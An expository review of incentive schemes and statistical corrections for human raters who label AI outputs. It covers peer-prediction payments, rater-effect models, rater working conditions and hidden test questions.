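In the simplest version, each rater picks the best few outputs. If two raters each pick three of ten outputs, their score is ten times the number of picks they share, minus nine. Two raters who pick at random share 0.9 picks on average, so their expected score is zero.

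The theorem requires the developer to fix the size of each tier in advance, although the sizes may differ between raters. On an ordinary five-point scale, raters decide how many outputs get each grade, which again gives them a reason to misreport. Suppose a rater in the five-grade model has impressions of 1.4 and 0.6 for two outputs, which both deserve a 4. Equal grades score zero. A peer has a 47% chance of grading the first output higher and a 30% chance of grading the second higher, so entering 5 and 4 instead earns 0.17 points on average. The payment therefore encourages raters to spread outputs over the scale more than the guidelines allow.

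If the developer gave a point whenever both raters ranked two outputs as equal, raters could all earn the maximum by giving every output the same grade, as they could if they were paid for agreeing on grades.

Fixed tiers avoid both problems because the rater doesn't choose how many answers go in each tier. Someone who reads ten excellent answers must still put three of them at the bottom. The tiers contain only relative information, though they may look like grades, so a developer can't get truthful grades by applying the Kendall tau payment to a five-point scale.

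### Paying for a single comparison

The Kendall tau payment works only if two raters order the same pair. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) propose a bonus-penalty payment for raters who each compare just one pair, even if no other rater sees that pair.

Suppose a rater says that A beats B. The developer finds a third output, C, a second rater who compared B with C, and a third rater who compared A with C. The first rater gains a point if the second prefers C to B and loses one if the second prefers B. The first rater also gains a point if the third prefers A to C and loses one if the third prefers C. If the first rater had said that B beats A, these gains and losses would be reversed.

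This works because a rater who prefers A can infer that A is probably better than average and B is probably worse, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. In the Thurstone model, if quality and error vary equally, the rater should expect C to beat B 58% of the time and A 42% of the time. An honest rater then earns 0.32 points on average, and a rater who lies loses as much. The total is never below −2, so the developer can add a fixed two points to avoid charging anyone.

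The bonus and penalty cancel out on average if the other raters' answers don't depend on the outputs. If everyone answers at random, for instance, everyone's expected score is zero.

The proof assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more reliably. It also assumes that raters are alike, while the Kendall tau payment allows some to be more accurate than others. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and it pays more than any other strategy that all raters might share, except everyone reversing their answers. Chen, Feng and Yu also prove that the payment is essentially unique. If the developer knows only that the second rater is more likely than the third to agree with the first, every payment that guarantees honesty is a multiple of this one plus an amount that the first rater can't influence.

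The researchers tested the payment on sushi rankings from 249 people. More than 75% had a positive average payment, compared with about half when the researchers replaced the answers with random ones. But they had chosen women of similar age and background who took more than five minutes over their rankings, partly to keep the group consistent. They report that the payment still worked in further tests with looser selection.

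The payment also requires at least three outputs per prompt, but the NVIDIA preference collections have two. Adding the necessary pairs can result in up to six times as many comparisons.

### Paying for effort as well as truth

A payment for honesty also has to be large enough to make reading worth the rater's time. In the bonus-penalty example, a rater who guesses earns nothing on average and a careful rater earns 0.32 points. If reading takes 50 cents' worth of time, each point has to be worth at least $1.55. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) makes the same argument for an earlier scheme. Raters who make no effort expect to earn nothing, so a developer who knows the highest cost of effort can scale up the payments to cover it.

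This is simple if raters either read or don't read, but real raters can also skim. Chen, Feng and Yu note that they would need further assumptions to cover more than two levels of effort.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model a rater who chooses both how hard to work and whether to report the result honestly. It is a principal-agent model, in which one party pays another whose work it can't fully observe. Its assumptions about preferences match those behind ordinary reward-model training. They presented the paper in July 2025 at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*.

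Manyika and colleagues define three properties that a payment should have: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. As the names suggest, these concern equilibria in which raters learn nothing, the incentive to be honest when others are, and the incentive to work. Manyika and colleagues propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and "hope to prove" that it has all three. This was a research plan at that point, so developers can't yet rely on the scheme as they can on the two theorems above.

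### What an order leaves out

An order contains no absolute level. If all three answers to a medical question are dangerous, one of them still comes first.

Developers can add a separate judgment for this. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters choose between two responses and also mark whether each one leaks sensitive information or omits something the task requires. But a yes-or-no label is a grade on a two-point scale. If leaks are rare, agreement pay gives raters a reason not to report them, as with the unusable code. Developers can also include a barely acceptable reference answer and reject whatever ranks below it. Raters must not recognize the reference answer, though, because the theorem assumes that no output starts with a disadvantage.

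An order also doesn't show how much better one output is than another. Suppose one version of a model corrects a dangerous dose in its answer to one prompt, and another version improves the wording of an answer to a different prompt. Each version wins one comparison, although the first improvement matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can systematically find the model that people prefer most. They collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better responses, and found that adding such judgments to training helped models prioritize the improvements with the most impact.

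Disagreement between raters can partly show how much better one output is than another. Raters split almost evenly over two similar outputs and agree about very different ones, and in the Thurstone model the size of the split gives the difference in quality. But the split measures how easily raters can tell two outputs apart, not how much the difference matters. Every rater will notice a spelling mistake in an otherwise identical answer, while only a few may notice the dangerous dose.

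### When raters don't share an order

Both theorems assume there is an order that everyone would ideally recognize, and they treat disagreement as error. This assumption is reasonable when raters judge factual accuracy, but less so when they judge politics or taste. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones, and everyone knows it. A rater who prefers gentle answers expects a peer to agree with her only 40% of the time. When she compares a blunt answer with a gentle one, reporting her preference truthfully scores −0.2 on average, while lying scores +0.2. Chen, Feng and Yu accept that their payment may fail in the same way when preferences are polarized.

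Raters with no settled preference cause a different problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency skews ratings in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random answers would only weaken the incentive to be honest, but when many raters share a bias unrelated to quality, paying them for agreement rewards that bias.

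Raters don't need to share an order of their own if the developer already wants a particular one. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it compared applicants' rankings with its researchers' and set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers. This suited the project's stated aim of aligning the model with the researchers' preferences, but it would be a poor way to learn what other people think.

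### Rankings and influence

Raters who are paid for agreement can still have a stake in the result. In the three-output example, a rater who wants to promote B can report the order B, A, C and lose only 0.26 points on average.

Lederer shows that a developer has little room to combine rankings in a way that makes lying useless, as the median does for grades. He assumes that raters want the final ranking to differ from their own on as few pairs of outputs as possible. With five or more outputs and an even number of raters, no rule is strategyproof if it treats raters equally and respects every preference that all of them share. The same is true of four outputs when the number of raters is a multiple of four. A computer search established the smallest cases, and proof-checking software verified the theorem.

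One of his examples uses the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the raters. Five raters report ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB, and the rule returns DABC. That differs from the fourth rater's true ranking, BCDA, on four pairs. If the fourth rater reports CBDA instead, the rule returns CDAB, which differs from BCDA on only three. The rater gains by moving their favorite, B, down to second in their report, even though B then drops from third place to last in the result.

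The exceptions are narrow. With three outputs, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably. With four outputs and three or five raters, some strategyproof rules meet Lederer's other requirements, but they can't always follow the majority, even when its preferences form a clear order. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that under mild assumptions RLHF follows the majority on each pair, so developers can't expect ordinary training to fall under the four-output exception. Even a strategyproof rule for each set of three outputs wouldn't protect a reward model trained on many sets together.

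Lederer also measures how much a rater can gain by lying in the worst case. With five outputs, a lie under the Kemeny rule can multiply the number of pairs that match the rater's real ranking by at least five. Rules that award points by position have no limit on this factor, because a rater whose honest report leaves no pair in the preferred order may still gain from lying. One such rule is the Borda count, which reward-model training can amount to. The best rule in Lederer's comparison sorts outputs by the worst position any rater gives them and limits the factor to three.

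Another way to encourage truthful reports is to charge raters for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun et al., 2025) extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charges to fine-tuning and proves that each party then does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others do. But these reports are reward models, which assign a number to each output. The charges depend on how much each party gains or loses, and a ranking doesn't contain that information.

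## Treating uneven use of the scale as habit and correcting for it

The fifth view on how to get usable ratings comes from psychometricians, who study how to measure qualities such as writing ability. They think that most raters mean what they enter but interpret the scale differently from one another. One rater saves the top grade for near-perfect work, and another gives it to anything without obvious faults. The payments and voting rules in the earlier sections are designed for a different problem, raters who misreport because they gain by it. If raters are fairly consistent, a developer can estimate each rater's habits from their ratings and correct for those habits without changing anyone's pay.

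In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) argue for correcting for raters' habits in ratings of AI outputs. Testing companies grade essays with large pools of trained, long-serving raters, and some research has found few large rater effects among them. AI developers often hire people for short projects, from pools that may be smaller and less well trained, so a few raters with strong habits can skew the labels. Better training would be the first remedy, but it is expensive.

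### The known habits

Severity is a tendency to give lower grades than other raters would, and leniency is the opposite. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, measured these tendencies at a firm whose AI agent conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, and two reviewers who split the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall score. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

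A rater isn't equally strict about everything. The two reviewers differed by 1.40 standard deviations on delays in the agent's replies but by 0.13 on the structure of the conversation. They disagreed most on judgments of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze. The reviewer who was stricter on the overall score flagged fewer critical failures.

Central tendency is the habit of staying near the middle of the scale, and extreme responding is the habit of favoring the ends. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed grades that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries on a seven-point scale, and one rater stood out for keeping to the middle. Some raters avoid only one end. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), the Italian rater never gave the maximum five stars, even to descriptions written by people. The experts in *Preferences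 Order, Ratings Anchor* differed widely in how much they favored the ends.

Drift is a change in a rater's standards over a session or a longer period. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that most statistical models of raters leave it out, although a grade may depend on what the rater has just graded. Survey researchers see similar anchoring when people rate themselves. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater graded some of the same images again six months later. The researchers looked at the images whose grades had changed and concluded that the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how they depicted the community, not that the images were ambiguous.

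### How much is noise within one rater

Correction works only on the consistent part of a rater's behavior, so it matters how often raters give the same item the same grade again. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When the Italian and German raters of audio descriptions regraded overall quality, their kappas were 0.72 and 0.80. The image rater's kappa after six months was 0.54, using a version that gives credit for near misses.

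Raters agree less with one another. Raters of news summaries had weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50, depending on what they were grading. These figures come from different tasks, so a developer can't subtract one from another to find how much disagreement comes from habit. But they suggest that raters are consistent enough for correction to reduce the error, though not to eliminate it.

Agreement figures can also mislead when most outputs get the same grade. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained raters graded each of 5,364 AI responses on six qualities. All three agreed 81% of the time, but a chance-corrected measure of agreement averaged only 0.28. If two raters each give the top grade to a random 90% of outputs, they agree on 82% of them without reading anything. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, also warns that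 tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Agreement statistics can't establish how much rater error there is or what type it is, as Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* points out, so finding that out requires a model of the raters.

### Separate cut-offs for each rater

The most common such model is the many-facet Rasch model. It assumes that each output has one underlying quality, θ, and that each rater has their own cut-offs between grades. If c(k) is a rater's cut-off between grades k − 1 and k, and P(k) is the probability that they enter k, then

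log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − c(k).

An output exactly at the cut-off between two grades is equally likely to get either one. One unit above the cut-off, the higher grade is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower. The cut-off is the sum of three parts: how demanding the criterion is, how severe the rater is, and where this rater places this particular grade. A severe rater has high cut-offs throughout. A rater with central tendency has widely spaced cut-offs, so the middle grades cover a wide range of quality, while an extreme responder has closely spaced ones. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler version in which raters differ in severity but share the same spacing, so it can correct for leniency but not for central tendency.

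Suppose the first rater follows the guidelines of the earlier five-grade model, with cut-offs at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The second rater's cut-offs are −6, −2, 2 and 6. For simplicity, both perceive quality without error. They grade the same six outputs:

| Quality (unknown to the developer) | −2.3 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
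| Second rater | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first rater gives the fifth output a 5 and the second gives it a 3, although they see the same quality. The developer can tell from the grades alone that the second rater's cut-off for a 4 is higher than the first rater's cut-off for a 5. At the low end of the scale, the first rater's lowest grade corresponds to a 2 from the second.

With more shared outputs, the developer can also estimate the distances between the raters' cut-offs. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the first rater gives a 5 to every output above 1.5, which is 6.7% of them. If the second rater gives a 4 or higher to only about a third of those outputs, or 2.3% of the total, the second rater's cut-off for a 4 is about 2.

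The correction changes what the developer learns from a disagreement. Averaging the 5 and the 3 gives a 4, which on the first rater's scale means a quality between 0.5 and 1.5. That is too low, because the first rater gives a 5 only when the quality is above 1.5. The second rater gives a 3 to anything between −2 and 2, so the two ratings together place the output between 1.5 and 2. But the correction can't restore distinctions that a rater never recorded. If only the second rater had graded the outputs at −1, 0 and 1, all three would have received a 3, and the developer couldn't tell them apart from the data.

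If the raters share no outputs, the second rater's many 3s might only mean that this rater saw mediocre work. A chain of shared outputs has to connect all the raters, though not every pair has to overlap. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend that three to five people rate each output and that developers mix the groups.

The raw scores in Zhang and Esposito's interviews rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month between March and August, because the stricter reviewer joined in May. After a correction for severity, they rose by 0.102 a month. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports the corrected trend. But the people being interviewed changed over the same period, which may explain part of that trend.

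The news summaries are a less certain case, because the corrected ranking of the systems that wrote them differed noticeably from the ranking by average grade, and no independent evidence showed which was right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also couldn't estimate one model for all the systems, so they fit the model to each system separately, which makes comparisons between systems less secure.

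Fitting a model can also show that a scale has too many grades. *Rating the Raters* (2026) improved the calibration of its hate speech scale by merging grades, leaving only two for questions such as whether a comment dehumanizes people.

The assumption of one underlying quality is harder to defend for contested outputs. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives the example of a tweet mocking Donald Trump, which three raters called offensive and three did not. A rater-threshold model would place the tweet somewhere in the middle and treat the split as a result of rater severity or noise, but the raters may disagree about whether political mockery is offensive. The paper proposes an index to find such items. It is twice the smaller of the shares of ratings at the two ends of the scale, multiplied by the share of ratings outside the middle.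 The tweet scores 1, the maximum. A developer could set such items aside before correcting the rest.

### Learning the habits without modeling them

A developer can also train a neural network to learn what each rater's grades imply. Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer the same 1,020 questions on an 11-point scale. The questions were about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they would be discussing politics at family gatherings. The researchers split the crowdworkers into groups of 20 and 19, then tried to predict the second group's answers to a question from the answers of a few people in the first.

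The simple method, regularized averaging, blended the distribution of the few known answers with the usual distribution across all questions. The learned method used a network trained on other questions that both groups had answered.

| Scale | Reduction in raters needed to match averaging |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 6% (17 instead of 18) |
| 5 points | 44% (about 10 instead of 18) |
| 11 points | 54% |

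The gain grows with the number of grades because averaging ignores much of the information in each grade. Averaging predicts how many people will answer 2 or lower only from how many of the sampled raters did, so it makes no difference whether the others entered 3 or 5. The network can use the exact grade together with the rater's habits, so a 3 from a usually harsh rater can be a sign that others will give higher grades.

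The reductions were smaller with prediction-error formulas closer to those used in RLHF, at 29% for a five-point scale and 36% for an eleven-point scale. Training the network also takes extra ratings. In Kagrecha and colleagues' example, averaging 20 ratings for each of 10,000 items takes 200,000 ratings. The network needs 14 per item, plus 20 more on each of 1,000 training items, for a total of 160,000, or 20% fewer.

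AI developers may save less than this. The crowdworkers answered on an 11-point scale, which the researchers later grouped into five points, and they answered questions about themselves instead of judging AI outputs. They also all answered every question, while the average rater in HelpSteer3-Preference labeled at most about 32 pairs, which is little data for learning a person's habits. And the network learns to predict other raters' answers, so if everyone avoids the top grade, a perfect prediction will avoid it too.

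### Assuming that errors average out

Both approaches need to know who gave each grade. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, don't need to know this because they assume that individual errors cancel out across the crowd. They turn preference-strength labels into numbers, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.5 for "same", 0.25 for "slightly worse" and 0 for "worse". Their only assumption about the labels is that, for any pair of responses, the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first response. They compare this to Galton's account of a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the mean guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

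Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. If raters can only choose a winner, 80% enter 1 and 20% enter 0. If they can also record a tie, the assumption holds when, for example, 60% enter 1 and 40% enter 0.5. The average is 0.8 in both cases, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06.

The usual formula for a reward model's training error is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the average label. Under the assumption, training on finer labels therefore targets the same reward model as training on choices between two options, but with less noise. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value means less risk that the reward model learns chance patterns in the training data.

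They tested this by training two small reward models. On a benchmark unlike the training data, moving from two labels to five raised accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. On data like the training data, the gains were under half a percentage point. The researchers generated the labels from a larger reward model, not from human raters, in a way meant to satisfy the assumption, so the test measures how much graded labels help if that assumption holds.

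The assumption fails when raters share a habit. If half of the raters who would have entered 1 for response A choose the tie out of caution, 30% enter 1 and 70% enter 0.5. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.65, and adding raters only makes the estimate of 0.65 more precise. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a definite meaning, but raters must then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

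### Telling habit from pay

In the worked example, the second rater's cut-offs (−6, −2, 2 and 6) are the same ones that raters reach after two rounds of reasoning in the earlier model of agreement pay. That rater might be cautious by temperament or trying to match colleagues. Both would produce the same grades, so a rater-threshold model would fit them equally well.

The cause of central tendency matters because correction assumes that cut-offs stay the same. A developer can estimate a habit in one project and correct for it in the next, but if central tendency comes from pay, the cut-offs will move when the vendor changes its bonus or its review, and the old correction will be wrong. Even without a known change in pay, the gap between Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers varied more than chance would explain, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches. Zhang and Esposito judged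 a constant correction good enough for trends over months but not for the level of a single batch.

A change that affects all raters at once is harder to detect. Zhang and Esposito note that if both reviewers' standards drifted together, no one could tell from the ratings whether the reviewers or the AI agent had changed. A new agreement bonus could also shift all raters at once. If they all moved toward the middle of the scale, no rater would look unusual, and the outputs would seem to have become more alike.

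The correction might also give raters who learn about it a new reason to misreport. Suppose a developer compares a rater's grades with other people's for the same ten outputs and adds the average difference to each of the rater's grades. A rater who wants to promote one output can enter 1 instead of 3 for the other nine. This lowers the rater's average by 1.8, so the developer adds 1.8 to all ten grades. The nine outputs end up at 2.8, almost where they started, and the favorite gains 1.8 points.

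An experiment could test whether compression comes from habit or pay by randomly assigning raters to different pay rules and giving them identical outputs and instructions. One group might receive a flat fee, another a bonus for agreeing with peers, and a third a bonus for matching a specialist. If compression is a habit, the groups should have similar cut-offs. If agreement pay causes it, the second group's cut-offs should be more spread out, and they should shift if the developer switches the pay rules halfway through. The experiment could also vary the average quality of the outputs. When most outputs are good, agreement pay should make grades bunch at 4, while a habit of choosing the middle should keep them near 3.

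In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016) randomly varied how they described a ten-cent bonus to 1,135 workers who labeled emotions in tweets. The wording made no significant difference on easy tweets. On hard ones, workers agreed most when the bonus was described as rewarding answers that matched other people's and were also "novel". Incentives can therefore change how people label identical items, at least where the right answer is unclear. But the emotion labels have no order, so the study can't show whether incentives move grades toward the middle of a scale.

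*Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) reports the closest experiment. Three randomly assigned groups of 50 workers graded the grammar, clarity and relevance of the same three short texts on three-point scales. Everyone earned 20 cents. One group received nothing more, another could earn a bonus of up to ten cents for agreeing with others in the group, and the third was offered the same bonus and also told that researchers had shown honesty to be the best way to earn it. Five university teachers of English supplied expert grades.

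The published averages and standard deviations are enough to work out how many workers chose the middle grade.

| | No bonus | Agreement bonus | Bonus and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance from expert grades over nine questions | 4.56 | 3.94 | 3.40 |
| Average agreement with others in the group | 50% | 53% | 58% |
| Middle grades, all questions | 35% | 34% | 32% |
| Middle grades where experts chose an end | 27% | 23% | 20% |
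| Average time (seconds) | 196 | 179 | 216 |

The agreement bonus did not make grades bunch in the middle. Workers with a bonus used the middle slightly less where the experts had chosen an end of the scale. The explanation seems to have helped too, and the researchers suggest that workers who didn't get it may have quickly guessed what their peers would say.

This is evidence against the idea that any payment for agreement compresses the scale, but it doesn't test the conditions under which the earlier model predicts compression. These workers graded only three texts, one of them made of random words, and had little reason to expect their peers to give middling grades. They also did the task only once, for a small bonus, and got no agreement scores that they could use to learn which grade was safe.

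## What raters are paid for in practice and how they respond

Unlike the workers in that experiment, people who rate AI outputs for a living may do it for months, on a timer and with a quality score that decides whether they get more work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes these conditions in the United States. The two groups surveyed 160 workers at 28 vendors between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them.

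The respondents found the survey through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Some respondents moderate content or write instead of rating. The sample is also small compared with the workforce, since The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. The percentages below therefore describe the respondents, not raters in general.

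### Hourly pay and time limits

Many raters earn an hourly wage. According to Nieman Lab, Scale AI's platform Outlier pays people by the hour for tasks such as grading outputs for factual accuracy and grammar. The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour, while Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and higher for specialists. A flat hourly wage doesn't reward any particular grade, so it gives raters no reason to lie, but also no reason to think hard. Pay per task rewards the fastest grade the vendor will accept.

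Time limits can turn hourly pay into something close to pay per task. Of the survey's respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A rater at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. A rater who takes ten minutes is still paid for only five. At $14 an hour, a wage that several Telus workers reported, the extra five minutes cost the rater $1.17. In the earlier scoring-rule example, a rater could earn up to $1.45 more by looking up a tax question, which would cover only about six unpaid minutes.

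Some time limits are stricter. A former Outlier worker said that on certain projects a task expired after an hour and the rater then earned nothing for it. A rater close to such a deadline earns more by submitting any grade than by letting the task expire.

Raters can also avoid slow tasks. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors choose their tasks from a dashboard. Skipping is more honest than guessing, but if careful raters skip long or difficult answers, raters who are willing to rush will grade more of them.

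Raters' instructions sometimes call for quick judgments. In guidelines for its early chatbot Bard, Google told some raters that they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One training example concerned the dosage of a blood pressure drug. Google later encouraged raters to skip specialized answers they lacked the expertise to approve. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to grade the parts they understood instead, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Raters who follow such instructions can give honest but poorly informed grades.

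### Reviewers and quality scores

Developers start checking raters before the work begins. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) describes how people who commission data work select workers through requirements and trial tasks. A trial task rewards the answer the developer expects, so raters have a reason to predict the developer's opinion before they grade anything real. In the survey, 53% of respondents said they weren't paid for time spent on qualification tests.

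Other workers often review a rater's grades. This rewards raters for giving the grade the reviewer would have given, which helps if the reviewer knows more than the rater but does harm if the reviewer knows less. A former Outlier worker with business expertise described being marked down by a reviewer who had none. Managers often preferred not to deal with an appeal and advised the worker to raise their average by doing more good work. A rater who follows that advice gains more from ten easy grades that nobody questions than from one difficult grade they have to defend. Consensus meetings create a similar pressure, because a rater can end an argument by adopting a colleague's grade.

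Low scores can cost raters their income. In the survey, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those earned nothing during the suspension. One Telus worker said the company rated workers weekly on quality-control tasks. A worker at GlobalLogic, a vendor for Google, said raters had to be 97% accurate, based on documents that didn't cover the variety of responses they saw. 14% of respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear.

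This is a problem for every payment scheme in the earlier sections, because a formula can steer raters only if they know, or at least trust, what it rewards. A rater who knows only that low scores lead to suspension has a reason to choose the grade a reviewer is least likely to question. When the rater is unsure, that is often a grade near the middle, as in the model of agreement pay. The survey didn't measure whether raters do this, so this is an inference from the rules.

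The vagueness may be deliberate. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said the platform explains little about suspensions "in order to prevent scammers". Even when such secrecy works, it leaves honest raters unable to tell what they should do differently.

### Raters who let an AI model do the work

A rater who is short of time can ask a chatbot for the answer. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), three contractors described OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted to using it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the company two of the contractors worked for, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes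 anyone it confirms has done it.

The internal instructions tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a rater's work. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion. They may not use detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or tell raters what looked suspicious.

Two of these signs appear only in written comments. In OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors write a summary of what the user wanted, then rate several responses and write critiques of them. But a rater could copy the ratings from a chatbot and write the critiques without help. As shown earlier, the ratings alone wouldn't reveal this. Fast completion is an ambiguous sign because time limits also reward honest raters for working quickly.

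Nobody knows how common the practice is. One contractor told Cox that people did it "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but this is one person's impression. The rule may deter highly paid specialists more than others, since an hour of lost work costs a specialist who earns $150 an hour ten times what it costs someone on the survey's median wage.

### The theory of hidden test questions

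Hidden test questions let a developer check raters without reviewing all their work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that can't see how much effort a rater puts in. The company estimates the effort from the rater's answers to hidden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test.

The simplest case shows how the incentive works. Let θ be the rater's effort and τ the pass mark. Each hidden question gives a score that equals θ on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average score then has a standard error of 1/√n, and the rater's safety margin, measured in standard errors, is

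z = √n × (θ − τ).

If the rater's effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, adding questions would make an unlucky failure rare very quickly, because the probability falls exponentially with n. But a rater who is almost certain to pass gains almost nothing from their last bit of effort, so they have a reason to relax. A small increase in effort raises the chance of the bonus at the rate √n × φ(z), where φ is the normal density, the familiar bell curve. The rater relaxes until this gain, multiplied by the bonus, equals the cost of the extra effort. If c is that cost divided by the bonus, the rater stops where

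φ(z) = c/√n.

The solution z grows about as fast as √(log n). The chance of failing is roughly φ(z)/z, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), far more slowly than with fixed effort. The table assumes c is 1 and the pass mark is low enough for the bonus to be worth pursuing.

| Hidden questions | Effort above the pass mark | Chance of failing | Chance of failing if effort had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
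| 25 | 0.24 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 2.1% | 0.0001% |

More questions let raters work closer to the pass mark, so a developer who wants better work has to raise the pass mark as well as add questions.

The chance of failing matters to the company because risk-averse raters want higher average pay to accept an uncertain bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks at the same rate of 1/√(n log n), and that no bonus test of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. Paying a small amount for each hidden question, depending on the answer, does better, with a loss proportional to 1/n. But it gives the company less direct control over how much effort raters choose.

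The theory suggests that hidden questions should have nearly certain answers, because a careful rater may otherwise fail through honest disagreement. They should also look like the rest of the work, or raters will save their effort for them. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions, chosen with an existing reward model. The developer takes the pairs of responses with the highest model confidence, and experts can then remove unsuitable ones. For most of the six preference datasets Liu and colleagues examined, the model's preference matched the recorded one on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence.

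This method selects pairs on which an AI model can already predict the human answer, so a rater who copies a good chatbot will probably pass. These questions can catch people who guess, but they are poorly suited to catching the contractors OpenAI's reviewers are looking for.

Liu and colleagues tested their approach with 90 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were hidden test questions, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these were ordinary pairs for which the reward model predicted the safer response with near certainty. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select, as in the attention checks common in surveys.

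| | Accuracy on other questions, passed both | Accuracy on other questions, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking test questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions seem to separate more accurate raters from less accurate ones. But the two gaps differ by only about four points, and with seven other questions per person and 45 people per group, chance alone could easily produce that difference. Because both groups could earn the same bonus, the experiment tests how well the questions sort raters, but not whether a bonus makes anyone work harder.

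### Grades that hidden questions don't check

Items used to check raters need answers that are known for sure. On a graded scale, these are mostly outputs that are excellent or terrible, and in comparisons they are mostly pairs in which one response is much better. Raters who know this can treat any item they find difficult as unchecked. They have to recognize the clear cases, but they lose nothing by choosing carelessly between a 3 and a 4. This follows from the theory, not from any experiment.

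Such questions can even push grades toward the extremes. The earlier tax rater saw a 0.40 chance that the right grade was 1 and a 0.25 chance that it was 5. Suppose that pay falls with distance from the right grade, and that the developer tests raters only on outputs that deserve a 1 or a 5, using both equally often. The rater's grade then affects their pay only if the right grade is 1 or 5. Given that it is one of those two, the chance of a 1 is 0.40/0.65, or 62%, so the rater expects to earn more by reporting 1 than by reporting the median, 2. If everyone has reason to believe that only extreme grades count, agreement pay and hidden questions can push the same rater in opposite directions.

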